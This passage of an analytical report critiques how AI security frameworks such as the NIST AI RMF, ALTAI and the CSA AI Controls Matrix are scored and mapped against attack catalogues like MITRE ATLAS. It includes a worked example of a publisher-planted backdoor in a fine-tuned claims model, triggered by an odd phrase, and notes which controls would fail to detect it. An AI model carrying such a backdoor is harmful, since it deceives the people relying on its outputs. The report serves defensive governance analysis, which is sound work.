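An attack vector is the route or method an attacker uses to get into a system, but the formula has no term for routes, methods or attackers. For each cause, it multiplies a share based on the number of concerns by a share based on their risk. If concerns are about equally risky whatever their cause, the two shares are almost the same, and the index is roughly the sum of the squared shares. Economists use this calculation, called the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, to measure how far a few companies dominate a market.

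The number of concerns in each category is enough to reproduce ALTAI's reported value of 0.51. It has 19 concerns about under-defined processes, 5 about ambiguous specifications and 4 about data vulnerabilities (recalculated):

(19/28)² + (5/28)² + (4/28)² = 0.460 + 0.032 + 0.020 ≈ 0.51

The same method gives the reported values for the other two frameworks.

| Framework | Concerns by root cause | Sum of squared shares (recalculated) | Reported index |
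|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | 32, 20, 16, 10 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| ICO toolkit | 11, 9, 8, 2 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| ALTAI | 19, 5, 4 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

The index therefore measures concentration. If someone picked an ALTAI concern at random, put it back and picked again, the two picks would have about a 51% chance of sharing a root cause. This could help ALTAI's maintainers, because it suggests that adding instructions to its under-defined processes would address most of the concerns.

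Madhavan and colleagues draw a much stronger conclusion. They describe ALTAI as the framework most exposed to attack and say its process-related weaknesses "represent concrete exploitation paths". To support that, they would have to show how an attacker could exploit a system whose developers had followed ALTAI, but the index contains no information about this.

The index has little to do with exposure. A framework with a single minor fault would get the maximum value of 1, because all its concerns would have the same cause. If the reviewers had found 14 more ambiguous passages in ALTAI, its index would have dropped from 0.51 to about 0.42 (recalculated). The index also depends on the choice of categories. Under-defined processes and ambiguous specifications are both kinds of missing detail, and another team might reasonably have combined them, which would have raised NIST's index from 0.29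 to 0.50 (recalculated) without any change to NIST's guidance.

### How the claim grew

The researchers and their laboratory, the Cyber Science Lab, have repeated the percentages elsewhere, usually without the formula. On its page about *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities*, the lab repeats the claim that NIST fails to address 69.23% of the identified risks. The phrase "identified risks" is technically defensible, because the reviewers did identify them, but someone who reads only the summary cannot tell that the risks are complaints about wording.

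Madhavan, Yazdinejad and colleagues (2025) made the broader claim that "60–80% of high-risk AI vulnerabilities remain unaddressed" in *Security-First AI Governance*, their slides for a July 2025 workshop in Venice. A vulnerability usually means a weakness in an actual system, such as a model that anyone can extract through its query interface, but the audit counted passages in documents. The lower end of the range also changed from 69% to 60%. The slides don't explain the change, though 60% is close to the 60.7% that the published counts give for ALTAI.

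In a description of a talk, Madhavan says up to 80% of high-risk issues remain "unmitigated, even when 'compliant'". This turns a claim about documents into one about organisations. A bank could follow the ICO toolkit, notice that its advice on security measures is vague, and install excellent safeguards anyway. On one workshop slide, Madhavan and colleagues list the focus on written frameworks rather than actual practice as a limitation.

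Another number on the slides similarly differs from the paper's version. Madhavan and colleagues' slides state that 55 AI security breaches in 2023 involved compliant systems, while *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* reports an increase of 55 incidents in AI-related security breaches. The headline of the article that the paper cites for this figure refers to 55 "AI incidents" during part of 2023 and does not mention security breaches or compliance.

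A more accurate claim about NIST would be that reviewers rated roughly two-thirds of their concerns about its guidance as high or extremely high risk. "Roughly two-thirds" covers both the 62.8% from the counts and the reported 69.23%, and mentioning the reviewers makes clear that the percentage reflects their judgement.

### What survives

The errors in the metrics don't undermine the list of concerns. If a passage on third-party models is too vague to follow, correcting a percentage doesn't change that. The reviewers considered most of the 136 concerns serious. They rated 85 as high or extremely high according to the published counts, or 99 as recalculated from the reported percentages.

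The 22 extremely high ratings, 19 about NIST's guidance and 3 about the ICO toolkit, may be the best place to start for anyone revising the frameworks. The conflict between the two definitions of "high" doesn't affect them, because the matrix and the written rule define "extremely high" the same way. But these ratings are the reviewers' opinions about what might happen, and nobody has checked them against records of actual attacks.

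NIST's guidance scores worst on the Risk Severity Index, the ICO toolkit on the compliance-security gap, and ALTAI on the Attack Vector Potential Index. These results don't contradict each other, because the metrics measure different things, namely the average rating, the share of serious ratings and the concentration of causes. But a hospital choosing between the frameworks can't tell from any of these metrics which framework would leave it most exposed to attack.

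According to *A Novel Model for Vulnerability Analysis through Enhanced Directed Graphs* (2021), hardly any security metrics have a solid theoretical basis or empirical evidence for their claimed correlations. For the Attack Vector Potential Index, such evidence might come from checking whether organisations that follow higher-scoring frameworks suffer more successful attacks. Madhavan and colleagues did not attempt this comparison, which would be difficult because companies rarely disclose their compliance records or the attacks they suffer.

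### What a real coverage percentage would need

A percentage that deserved the usual reading of "69% unaddressed" would start from the attacks. *AI security standards*, according to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), have to settle which components need protection, what threatens them and what counts as adequate protection. Someone who wants to measure coverage has to make the same decisions before reading the framework. The calculation itself is simple:

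coverage (%) = (attacks covered to a chosen standard ÷ all attacks on the list) × 100

The list has to come from outside the document and be the same for every framework. Otherwise a framework could do well just because its reviewers thought of fewer attacks. Researchers have used a shared list for AI risks in general, and FM magazine's *Research uncovers 'critical' knowledge gaps in AI governance* reports that the average risk framework mentioned 34% of the subdomains on it.

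The analyst also has to decide what "covered" means, and that choice can completely change the result. The next table applies the coverage scale to the seven attacks graded earlier for the general frameworks. All the percentages were calculated for this report.

| Document | Attack at least named | Work assigned | Control specified | Test given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI RMF | 5 of 7 (71%) | 1 of 7 (14%) | 0% | 0% |
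| Generative AI Profile | 7 of 7 (100%) | 7 of 7 (100%) | 2 of 7 (29%) | 0% |
| ALTAI, Requirement 2 | 3 of 7 (43%) | 3 of 7 (43%) | 0% | 0% |

A coverage percentage is almost meaningless without a stated standard for what counts as coverage. The AI RMF covers more attacks than ALTAI if a mention is enough, but fewer if the document has to assign work. The Generative AI Profile covers every attack if the standard is assigned work, and none if the standard is a test. Its 29% for controls is also generous, because that figure counts a safeguard against personal data in a model's outputs as a control for all privacy inference.

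The audit's percentages also depend on the choice to count every attack equally. A carmaker might care most about evasion, because an altered road sign could cause a crash, while a company that sells access to a language model might care more about extraction and weight theft. Splitting an attack into several entries gives it more influence on the total. If the list had separate entries for membership inference, reconstruction and property inference, ALTAI's 43% would fall to 33% (recalculated), because Requirement 2 names none of them.

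Several people should grade the document independently and report how often their grades differed before they discussed them. They should also specify the edition and any companion documents they included, since adding the Generative AI Profile to the AI RMF raises the share of attacks with assigned work from 14% to 100%. They should publish the provision behind each grade so that others can challenge it. ALTAI's 43% for assigned work depends on a single question about three attacks, and it would fall to zero if a stricter analyst counted that question as only a mention.

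## Mapping attacks onto framework provisions

An analyst can find the attacks a framework leaves out by taking a list of attacks and looking for provisions on each one. The result is a crosswalk, a table that links items in one document to items in another. If the framework has nothing on prompt injection, the row for that attack stays empty. A line-by-line audit of the framework could easily miss the same gap. But a crosswalk only finds gaps for attacks on the list, so the choice of list matters.

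### Choosing a catalogue

The usual sources for a list of attacks are MITRE ATLAS, OWASP's lists, and NIST's taxonomy of attacks. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, bases ATLAS on real attacks and on demonstrations by red teams. ATLAS follows the format of ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems, which many security teams already know. OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security, publishes a top ten of risks for applications built on language models. This top ten suits a small company with a chatbot, but it has no entry for evasion attacks on a fraud detector.

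The catalogues also divide attacks differently. Kiribuchi and colleagues have a single entry for prompt injection, which includes direct attempts by the user, and they match it to six entries in NIST's taxonomy and four in ATLAS. A framework that ignores prompt injection would therefore have six gaps when checked against NIST's taxonomy and four when checked against ATLAS. Kiribuchi and colleagues also list attacks missing from ATLAS, such as property inference, in which the attacker estimates a fact about the whole training set. An analyst who used ATLAS would report no gap for property inference even if the framework did not address it.

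A framework can also cover an attack that the catalogues omit. Kiribuchi and colleagues match all but one of the eleven attacks to an entry in NIST's taxonomy or ATLAS. The exception is adversarial fine-tuning, which removes a model's safeguards through further training, yet NIST's Generative AI Profile has an action on it (MS-2.7-008). An analyst who used either catalogue to assess the profile would probably not count that action.

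ATLAS changes quickly too. According to *MITRE ATLAS explained*, a guide from the security company Vectra AI, ATLAS grew from 66 techniques in October 2025 to 84 after an update that November. If a framework had covered every technique in October and MITRE only added techniques, its coverage could have fallen to 79% a month later without any change to the framework. A coverage figure therefore depends on the version of ATLAS as much as on the edition of the framework.

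### Building the table

Next the analyst decides what counts as one attack and one provision. For example, ATLAS has a technique called "Backdoor ML Model" with two sub-techniques, in which the attacker either poisons the model's weights or hides malicious code in the model file. A safeguard against malicious code counts as covering the whole technique if the analyst counts techniques, but only half if the analyst counts sub-techniques.

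The AI RMF has 72 subcategories. Comparing each of them with 84 attack techniques takes 6,048 decisions, or about 50 hours at 30 seconds each. If reviewers check only the provisions that look relevant, an empty cell in the mapping may just mean that nobody compared that pair.

The analyst also needs a written rule for grading each link. *AI Deployment and Cyber Governance Failures in Public-Sector Organizations* (Salahuddin, Rooney and Hasan, 2026) uses three grades: "full" for explicit operational controls or accountability structures, "partial" for general guidance that needs substantial adaptation, and "none" for no relevant provision. "Full" is fairly easy to get because an accountability structure alone is enough. A framework could earn it by making a named manager responsible for data poisoning, without any guidance on how to address it. On this report's coverage scale, assigning responsibility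 reaches only the second step (assigned work), while an operational control reaches the third.

Two people should then code the table separately. The share of cells on which they agree is a poor check because nearly all the cells are empty. If each coder links 100 of the 6,048 pairs and only 50 of those links match, they disagree on 100 pairs but still agree on 98% of the table, even though each missed or rejected half of the other's links. Krippendorff's alpha, which Madhavan and colleagues used in their audit, accounts for the high agreement expected when most cells are empty. In this example it would be about 0.49, far below the usual standard of 0.8.

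Finally, the coders discuss their disagreements and a third person settles any that remain.

### A worked example: the backdoored model

Suppose an insurer downloads a free language model and fine-tunes it to flag suspicious claims. The model's publisher has planted a backdoor that makes the model pass any claim containing a certain odd phrase as genuine.

The closest ATLAS entry is "ML Supply Chain Compromise: Model" (AML.T0010.003). NISTAML.051 is the best fit among NIST's identifiers for model poisoning because NIST places it under supply-chain attacks.

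The coders agree to rate a provision "full" if an insurer that followed it as written would stop or find the backdoor. They rate it "partial" if it leads someone to examine the model or its source in a way that might help, and "none" otherwise.

They start with the AI RMF and then move to specific controls, some from NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue and others from the AI Controls Matrix of the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), an industry non-profit. *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (Bregkou, 2026) describes the latest version of the matrix. The codes below were made for this report.

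| Provision or control | What the insurer does | Effect on the backdoor | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI RMF, GOVERN 6.1 | Writes a policy on third-party AI risks | None, unless the policy happens to include tampering | None |
| AI RMF, MAP 4.1 | Maps the risks of each component | Might lead someone to question the publisher | Partial |
| AI RMF, MEASURE 2.7 | Evaluates and documents security | Might find it, if testers look for backdoors | Partial |
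| AI RMF, MANAGE 3.2 | Monitors the pre-trained model | Might reveal it after someone uses the phrase | Partial |
| SP 800-53, SI-7 (integrity) | Checks files for unauthorised changes | None, because the file is exactly what the publisher released | None |
| SP 800-53, SR-4 (provenance) | Records where the model came from | Might expose a publisher with a bad reputation | Partial |
| CSA, STA-09 (bill of materials) | Lists the components of each service | Shows which services to fix once someone reports the backdoor | Partial |
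| CSA, MDS-13 (secure serialization) | Stores and loads models in a safe way | None, because the fault is in the weights | None |

The first coder might have given GOVERN 6.1 a "partial", since tampering is a third-party risk. The second might object that the insurer could comply by writing a policy that covers only copyright. Under their rule the second coder is right, because the insurer can write a policy without examining the model or its source. The coders would then need to check that they had treated similar provisions the same way.

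The specific controls do no better here than the general provisions. MDS-13, for example, concerns serialization, which means saving a model as a file. Some file formats can carry code that runs when someone opens the file. A safer format removes that danger, which is the second kind of backdoor in ATLAS, but not the first kind, which is the insurer's problem. An analyst who matched the word "backdoor" to MDS-13 without separating the two would wrongly record the first kind as covered.

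The rating also depends on how the attack was carried out. If a hacker had replaced the model on the download site, the rating for SI-7 could change from "none" to "full", because comparing the file with the publisher's hash would expose the swap, provided the hacker couldn't change the hash too. A single row for "backdoored model" would hide this difference.

Nothing in the table is rated "full", and it is hard to see what would earn that rating, because testers could try thousands of phrases without finding the right one.

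### Mappings onto security controls

*SAFE-AI*, by Kressel, Perrella and colleagues at MITRE (2025), links threats from ATLAS to controls in NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue. They wrote it for security staff working on systems such as those of US federal agencies, because NIST had not yet adapted the catalogue to AI. NIST's own control overlays are still unfinished.

The mapping divides a system into four elements: its environment (such as networks and storage), the AI platform (the software around the model), the model, and the data used to train and tune it. A table shows which controls address each threat in each element. This is useful because the same control can require different work in different elements. For example, limiting access to the data stops people from editing training records, while limiting access to the model stops them from copying its weights.

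Kressel and colleagues also discuss residual risk, the risk that remains after an organisation has applied the controls. Without that discussion, a crosswalk can give the impression that a threat listed with a control needs no more attention. They add more than thirty pages of interview questions and answers for assessors, who may know ordinary IT well but have never examined an AI system.

SAFE-AI leaves out fairness and explainability because they aren't directly related to security. It therefore avoids a weakness of the audit by Madhavan and colleagues, which counted vague lines about bias as security concerns. SAFE-AI covers many ATLAS techniques but not all, and it dates from April 2025, before the catalogue grew. It also helps an organisation choose controls without showing that they work.

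The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Controls Matrix* is broader, with 247 controls in 18 domains, including 13 controls in a domain for model security. It classifies each control by features such as who is responsible for it, which stage of a model's life it applies to and what kind of threat it addresses. A company that only buys AI services can use these labels to find the controls it is responsible for.

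CSA compared the matrix with five other documents and recorded how much of each control was missing from them.

| Document | No gap | Partial gap | Full gap | CSA's rating of alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BSI AIC4 (German criteria for AI cloud services) | 210 | 34 | 3 | Highest |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | 145 | 97 | 5 | High |
| AIUC-1 (a certification for AI agents) | 70 | 73 | 104 | High |
| EU AI Act | 50 | 112 | 85 | Moderate |
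| NIST AI RMF and Generative AI Profile | 18 | 119 | 110 | Lower |

NIST's guidance has a full gap for 110 of the 247 controls, or 45%. This is not the share of AI security that NIST misses, because CSA built the matrix on its cloud computing controls, so it includes data centres, encryption keys and business continuity. Bregkou says NIST deliberately leaves such matters to other documents, including SP 800-53.

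Open Security Architecture's *CSA AI Controls Matrix v1.0.3* provides some support for this explanation. It scores how well SP 800-53 covers the 243 controls in an earlier version of the matrix, and the average is 74.4%. An organisation that used SP 800-53 alongside the AI RMF would probably have far fewer gaps than CSA's table suggests. The average is hard to interpret, though, because coverage depends heavily on the threshold used. SP 800-53 covers 15% of the matrix if only "full" coverage (85% or more) counts, and 81% if "substantial" coverage (65% or more) also counts (recalculated).

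Scope doesn't fully explain NIST's result. Even if all 110 full gaps concern infrastructure, NIST's guidance completely matches only 18 of the other 137 controls (13%, recalculated) and partly matches the remaining 119. This fits the earlier finding that NIST often assigns work without specifying a control.

CSA's ratings are less useful than its counts because CSA doesn't treat deliberate omissions consistently. AIUC-1 has almost as many full gaps as NIST's guidance but is rated "High" because, Bregkou says, it deliberately leaves 97 of its 104 missing controls to other standards. Bregkou describes NIST's omissions as deliberate too, yet NIST's guidance is rated "Lower". That rating may still be fair, since NIST's guidance has far fewer complete matches.

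### The research behind the UK code

Most analysts map documents that are already published, but the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) commissioned its research before writing its code of practice, when the results could still influence the provisions.

DSIT's *Cyber security risks to artificial intelligence* (2024) maps vulnerabilities onto the stages of an AI system's life cycle and separates those specific to AI from ordinary software flaws. This separation is sensible because a company's existing security programme may already deal with the ordinary flaws. CFOtech UK reports that there are 23 vulnerabilities in total. The accountancy firm Grant Thornton and Manchester Metropolitan University did the research, reviewing academic papers and reports from governments and industry, and interviewing experts.

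For *Cyber Security for AI Recommendations*, the start-up Mindgard searched for defences in sources ranging from academic work to news articles and technical blogs. IT Security Guru (2024) reports that this produced 45 recommendations. Calculating a coverage figure from 45 recommendations and 23 vulnerabilities requires linking them, because ten recommendations might all address the same vulnerability. The recommendations also show what experts advise, which isn't always what works.

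The UK government's *A call for views on the cyber security of AI* says that commissioned research informed the draft code. Officials also mapped recommendations from industry and other governments to make sure the code supported them. Despite this work, the finished code's provisions include little that is specific to prompt injection.

Lancaster University's *Lancaster researchers identify ‘blind spots’ in AI security research* describes a later review for DSIT. The review's lead author says AI security "goes beyond the models themselves" and needs more study across the whole lifecycle. If researchers concentrate on models, a catalogue drawn from their papers will too, and so will any crosswalk based on that catalogue.

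### Comparisons of several frameworks

In the earliest of these comparisons, from 2024, McIntosh and colleagues examined how well four governance frameworks suited language models. The comparison is already dated because both the frameworks and the models have since changed.

*Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (Huwyler, 2025) sorts threats into nine domains with 53 sub-threats to help companies estimate what an AI failure would cost them. It links three of its domains (misuse, privacy and bias) to AI RMF subcategories, but has no such links for poisoning, adversarial attacks, supply-chain attacks or theft of intellectual property. The AI RMF has at least something on all four, so the missing links are gaps in the mapping.

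The domains also overlap. The insurer's model could go under "tainted open-source models" in the poisoning domain or "compromised pre-trained model" in the supply-chain domain. Extraction appears in both the adversarial and intellectual-property domains. A company that added up its expected losses by domain could count the same theft twice.

Salahuddin and colleagues rate how fully five frameworks cover ten causes of failure in public bodies. The causes include "shadow AI", where employees use AI tools without approval, and "speed asymmetry", where staff adopt AI faster than their organisation can write rules for it. They rate the AI RMF "full" for two causes, "partial" for five and "none" for three. All five frameworks are rated "none" for shadow AI and for alert fatigue, which is when security staff miss real warnings among too many false ones.

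None of the ten causes is evasion, poisoning or extraction. The closest is supply-chain exposure, for which the AI RMF is rated "partial". The comparison is more useful to a ministry worried about staff pasting confidential files into a chatbot than to one worried about attackers.

Some of the ratings are also debatable. GOVERN 1.6 in the AI RMF calls for an inventory of AI systems. An inventory won't reveal tools that employees keep quiet about, but it gives an organisation a reason to look for them, which could be enough for a "partial" on shadow AI under the paper's own rule. The table rates the AI RMF "partial" on both speed asymmetry and the "governance vacuum", in which no department is responsible for employees' use of AI, but according to the text, the framework doesn't address either. Salahuddin and colleagues probably mean that it doesn't address them in enough detail, since that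 is how they put it in the abstract.

Dhiman argues, in a paper on ISO/IEC 42001, the AI RMF and the EU AI Act, that even a correct link between two frameworks can mislead. The AI Act regulates particular systems and the companies that supply or use them, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation manages AI as a whole. A hospital may have an excellent certified management system and still use a diagnostic model that is easy to fool, so a link between an ISO control and an article of the Act can't show that the model meets the article. Dhiman describes the proper mapping as many-to-many, with one activity producing several records for different purposes.

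Dhiman's taxonomy is too coarse to measure coverage of attacks. One of its eight domains combines accuracy, robustness and security, so a hospital could file extensive evidence of diagnostic accuracy under that domain and nothing on data poisoning. The taxonomy suits Dhiman's purpose, which is to save organisations from collecting the same evidence three times, but a security team would need to split that domain into separate attacks.

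*The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) labels each link between a risk and a framework provision by its strength, which is a better way to record them. For a model that leaks personal data, it records an exact match with a control in AIUC-1, a close match with the data-privacy risk in NIST's profile, and a narrow match with Article 15 of the AI Act. It also keeps an empty slot for any form of the risk that its authors can't yet test, such as leaks from one customer to another, so the gap stays visible.

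But they overstate what the links prove. They say that seven frameworks "require" organisations to control this leakage, but two of the seven, MIT's AI Risk Repository and IBM's AI Risk Atlas, are catalogues of risks and contain no requirements. A link shows only that two documents deal with the same subject. To show coverage, the analyst still has to read what each document tells an organisation to do.

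### Links to risk in general

Huwyler's links for misuse show how a crosswalk can exaggerate coverage. Huwyler links the misuse domain, which includes prompt injection, to GOVERN 1.5 and MANAGE 2.3. GOVERN 1.5 covers monitoring and periodically reviewing the risk-management process. MANAGE 2.3 covers responding to newly identified risks that were previously unknown, but prompt injection has been well known for years. An organisation could meet both subcategories without ever testing its chatbot for hidden instructions.

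A simple way to test a mapping is to replace the attack with an unrelated risk. If the provision still applies, the mapping isn't evidence that the framework covers the attack. GOVERN 1.5, for example, applies just as well to a burst pipe above the server room as to prompt injection. The test would also cast doubt on some of the "partial" codes in the insurer's table. MAP 4.1 passes only because it involves examining the component that contains the backdoor.

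### When the mapper sells the remedy

Companies that sell AI security products also publish crosswalks. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) compares Cisco's own catalogue with ATLAS, NIST's taxonomy, OWASP's lists and other industry frameworks on seven dimensions. Cisco's catalogue gets a "yes" on all seven, and none of the others gets more than one.

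The choice of dimensions explains much of this result. They include coverage of several agents working together, coverage of images and sound as well as text, and the combination of security with harmful content, all of which Chang and colleagues also set as design goals for Cisco's catalogue. NIST never tried to combine attacks and harmful content in one scheme, so it was unlikely to score well on that dimension. More surprisingly, NIST's taxonomy gets only a "partial" for AI security, although attacks on AI are its whole subject.

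Xage's *Securing AI Systems with Zero Trust* maps the company's own access-control products onto ATLAS. The mapping shows buyers which techniques Xage claims to address, but someone independent would need to test the claim. The UK research has a milder version of this problem. Mindgard had a commercial interest in the defences it was reviewing because, as CFOtech UK notes, it sells a platform that protects against threats such as data poisoning and model theft.

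CSA is a non-profit and gives its matrix away, but it also runs a certification scheme that uses the matrix. Each gap it finds in another framework is a reason to adopt its own. The counts may still be right, but readers can judge them more easily when the mapper publishes the reason for each link and when the criteria are set by someone without a product to sell.

### Mistaken identifiers

Some crosswalks cite provisions that don't exist or that are about something else. Salahuddin and colleagues, for example, rate the AI RMF's coverage of speed asymmetry as "partial" because of "GV.OC-04", which they describe as a provision on keeping pace with AI. That identifier is from NIST's Cybersecurity Framework 2.0, not the AI RMF, and the provision concerns understanding which of an organisation's services outsiders depend on.

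*CORTEX* (Muhammad, Yow and colleagues, 2025), which presents a method for scoring AI risks, correctly names the AI RMF's four functions in its introduction. Its literature review wrongly lists five, adding Monitor and Document and omitting Govern. The table lists these errors and several others, checked against NIST's texts.

| Paper | Claim | NIST's text |
|---|---|---|
| Salahuddin and colleagues | GV.OC-04 is part of the AI RMF | It belongs to the Cybersecurity Framework |
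| Same paper | SC.AS-01 and SC.AS-02 are the Cybersecurity Framework's supply-chain outcomes | The supply-chain category is GV.SC |
| Same paper | The AI RMF has an "Explain function" | It has no such function; MEASURE 2.9 deals with explaining models |
| Muhammad and colleagues | The functions are Map, Measure, Manage, Monitor and Document | They are Govern, Map, Measure and Manage |
| Huwyler | MAP 1.2 addresses privacy threats | It is about involving people from different disciplines; MEASURE 2.10 deals with privacy |
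| Kressel and colleagues | The AI RMF lists twelve AI risks | The list is in the Generative AI Profile |

A rating can be right even when the identifier cited for it is wrong. The Cybersecurity Framework has detailed outcomes on supply chains, so its "full" rating for supply-chain exposure may be correct. The AI RMF's "partial" rating for speed asymmetry might also be right, since GOVERN 1.5 includes deciding how often to review the risk management process. The AI RMF's "full" rating for explaining AI decisions is harder to defend, because MEASURE 2.9 describes an outcome and the paper's rule requires explicit controls or accountability structures.

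The mistake in *CORTEX* could do more damage in a crosswalk built from it. Two of the five columns would have no subcategories, and all 19 Govern subcategories would be left out, including the two on third-party risks.

Kressel and colleagues' mistake has little effect on their controls, which come from ATLAS and SP 800-53. But their version of the list also shortens NIST's description of information security, keeping the part about attackers who use AI to hack other systems and dropping the part about attacks on AI itself. Someone who relied on their list could conclude that NIST had overlooked those attacks.

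These errors are easy to make because NIST abbreviates "Govern" to "GV" in both the Cybersecurity Framework and the Generative AI Profile, and few readers know either numbering system by heart. Putting the wording of each provision next to its identifier would easily prevent them, because anyone compiling a crosswalk would then notice that a line about outside stakeholders has nothing to do with the speed of AI adoption.

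### Where the mappings agree

The most consistent finding across the mappings is that general AI frameworks lack specific controls. CSA finds complete matches in NIST's guidance for few of its own controls, and Salahuddin and colleagues rate the AI RMF "partial" more often than they give it any other rating. These results aren't fully independent, since both depend on the assumption that good provisions are detailed. NIST chose to leave out such detail, so the results confirm a known feature of the AI RMF more than they reveal a hidden fault.

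Supply-chain risk is among the best-covered subjects. Salahuddin and colleagues rate its coverage as "full" in both the Cybersecurity Framework and ISO/IEC 27001, a general security standard, and as "partial" in the AI RMF. These ratings call for caution, because none of the supplier provisions in the insurer's example would reliably catch the backdoor.

The worst-covered attacks are harder to identify because these mappings mostly grade whole frameworks or broad domains. Prompt injection is a strong candidate, since the AI RMF and the UK code cover it so little. Bregkou also lists a dedicated prompt-injection control among seven AI-specific controls missing from AIUC-1, even though that standard is for AI agents, which are especially exposed to the attack. The AI RMF also covers weight theft poorly, although SP 800-53 can largely fill that gap.

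An attack with a low score isn't always the most dangerous or the hardest to stop. To judge that, an organisation needs a different kind of mapping, such as the one in *FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025), which links each attack to the conditions it needs and the damage it could do.

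## Machine-coded surveys of many governance documents

Comparing one framework with one catalogue of attacks by hand can take about 50 hours, which makes the method impractical for hundreds of laws and guidelines. For its governance map, the MIT AI Risk Initiative uses a language model to score more than 1,000 documents on how fully they address 24 kinds of AI risk, including attacks on AI systems.

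### How the mapping works

The documents come from AGORA, the archive run by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Arnold, Schiff and colleagues write in *Introducing the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA)* that it collects laws, regulations, standards and similar texts that "directly and substantively" address AI. It generally leaves out older laws that apply to AI but weren't written for it. For example, it excludes the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 but would include guidance on applying that Act to discriminatory AI. The archivists also split large laws into parts. Each AI provision in the annual US defence authorisation act becomes a separate entry, so a count of AGORA documents isn't a count of laws.

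The risks come from MIT's own taxonomy, which has seven domains divided into 24 subdomains. Subdomain 2.2, "AI system security vulnerabilities and attacks", covers exploitable weaknesses in AI systems, in the tools developers build them with, and in hardware. Attacks that use AI belong to a different subdomain. This separation improves on NIST's "Information Security" tag, which mixes the two. Leaks of personal data also have their own subdomain (2.1), so an analyst interested in membership inference would have to look there as well.

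Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, reads each document and gives it one of three scores for each subdomain. The middle column below summarises the rubric as it appears in Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*. The last column places each score on this report's coverage scale.

| Score | What the document contains | Nearest step on the coverage scale |
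|---|---|---|
| 1 (none) | No mention of the risk | Below the first step |
| 2 (minimal) | A brief mention, with no specific measures | Named (1) |
| 3 (good) | Comprehensive measures with clear procedures, typically a paragraph or more | Anything from assigned work (2) to a test (4) |

A score of 3 is only a loose sign that a document specifies a control, because the rubric scores length as well as content. A single sentence telling a bank to check each supplied data file against the publisher's hash specifies a control but is probably too short for a 3. A full paragraph on how a committee will meet, consult and report on AI security could earn a 3 without specifying any safeguard. Hung and colleagues also describe the top score more leniently in their text, as requiring "clear and specific references" and multiple sentences of description. A long explanation of data poisoning that recommends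 no action would meet that standard but not the one in the table.

Subdomain 2.2 is also too broad to show which attacks a document covers. It combines evasion, poisoning, extraction, weight theft and prompt injection with ordinary software flaws in a single score. A law with three detailed paragraphs on securing computer chips could get the top score without mentioning any of those five attacks.

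### How security scores

The newest results are for the United States. Hung and colleagues took the 684 federal documents in AGORA whose last major activity, such as a proposal or an enactment, fell between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. Security comes first, second or seventeenth among the subdomains, depending on the measure. (The last two ranks are this report's own count from the published figures.)

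| Measure | Result for security | Rank | Highest-ranked subdomain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents that mention the risk | 332 of 684 (49%) | 1st of 24 | Security |
| Documents with good coverage | 73 of 684 (11%) | 2nd of 24 | Governance failure (107) |
| Share of mentions that reach good coverage | 73 of 332 (22%) | 17th of 23 | Toxic content (17 of 38, or 45%) |

The third measure, which Hung and colleagues call depth, has only 23 ranks because no document mentions the welfare of AI systems. Like the audit's gap percentage, depth falls when minor text is added. For example, 100 more bills with one sentence each on AI security would lower security's depth from 22% to 17% (recalculated). Toxic content scores high partly because few documents mention it in passing. The count of 73 documents is a better guide to how much detailed federal text on security exists than either of the percentages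 beside it.

Security has the second-highest number of good scores, and even that ranking may be too low. Only governance failure, meaning oversight that is inadequate or can't keep up with AI, has more. In an earlier version of its *AI Governance Map*, the MIT AI Risk Initiative warned that the model interpreted this subdomain so poorly that nobody should use the result. The current rubric is meant to fix this by telling the model not to count a description of governance structures unless the document explains how they might fail. If the model still counts too many, security could be first on this measure too.

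A few scoring errors could also change the ranking by depth. If a human reviewer raised 15 of the 259 documents with minimal coverage of security to a score of 3, security would rise from 17th to 14th (recalculated). Its lead in mentions is less sensitive to such errors, because the model would have to be wrong about 65 documents for governance failure to draw level, assuming its other scores were right.

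Emerging Technology Observatory's *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA* also found that security was the most common risk-related tag, using AGORA's own tags, which people assign. It covered 147 AI-related laws that Congress enacted between January 2020 and March 2025. The analysts think security ranked first because so many of the laws concern defence.

Some of these laws have little to do with attacks on AI. One provision tagged as security requires the Secretary of Defense to evaluate cybersecurity products for mobile devices. Another, much more relevant provision creates an AI Security Center at the National Security Agency, whose tasks include guidance against "counter-artificial intelligence techniques". This provision assigns work to a government body, but a hospital or a bank would have to wait for the guidance to learn what to do. The observatory found that Congress mostly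 commissions studies, assessments and further governance documents, and that very few of the laws set performance requirements for AI systems.

### Binding and voluntary documents

MIT also sorts the documents into "hard law", which creates obligations that a court or authority can enforce, and "soft law", such as guidelines and voluntary standards. This could help show whether binding texts treat security in more detail than voluntary ones like the AI RMF. But the MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that the overwhelming majority of the documents are hard law from the United States, so there are far fewer documents for a comparison with voluntary guidance, or with the EU and the UK. MIT's interactive charts let users filter the scores by jurisdiction and legal status, but its written findings don't break down the security results by either.

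Only 43% of the documents labelled "hard law" are enacted, while 46% are defunct and the rest are proposals. A bill that died in committee can therefore count as binding law with good coverage of security. Hung and colleagues also include proposals, so they describe their results as a measure of "documentary attention". They give every document equal weight, so a narrow bill on one agency's software counts as much as a major executive order.

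### Attention and vulnerability by sector

Hung and colleagues were mainly interested in whether federal documents concentrate on the parts of the economy that AI could harm most. They compared the scores with a survey in which 272 experts rated how vulnerable 14 sectors were to each risk, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely). For each pair of a risk and a sector, they calculated a gap:

gap = (vulnerability rating − 1) ÷ 4 − share of documents on the risk that also mention the sector

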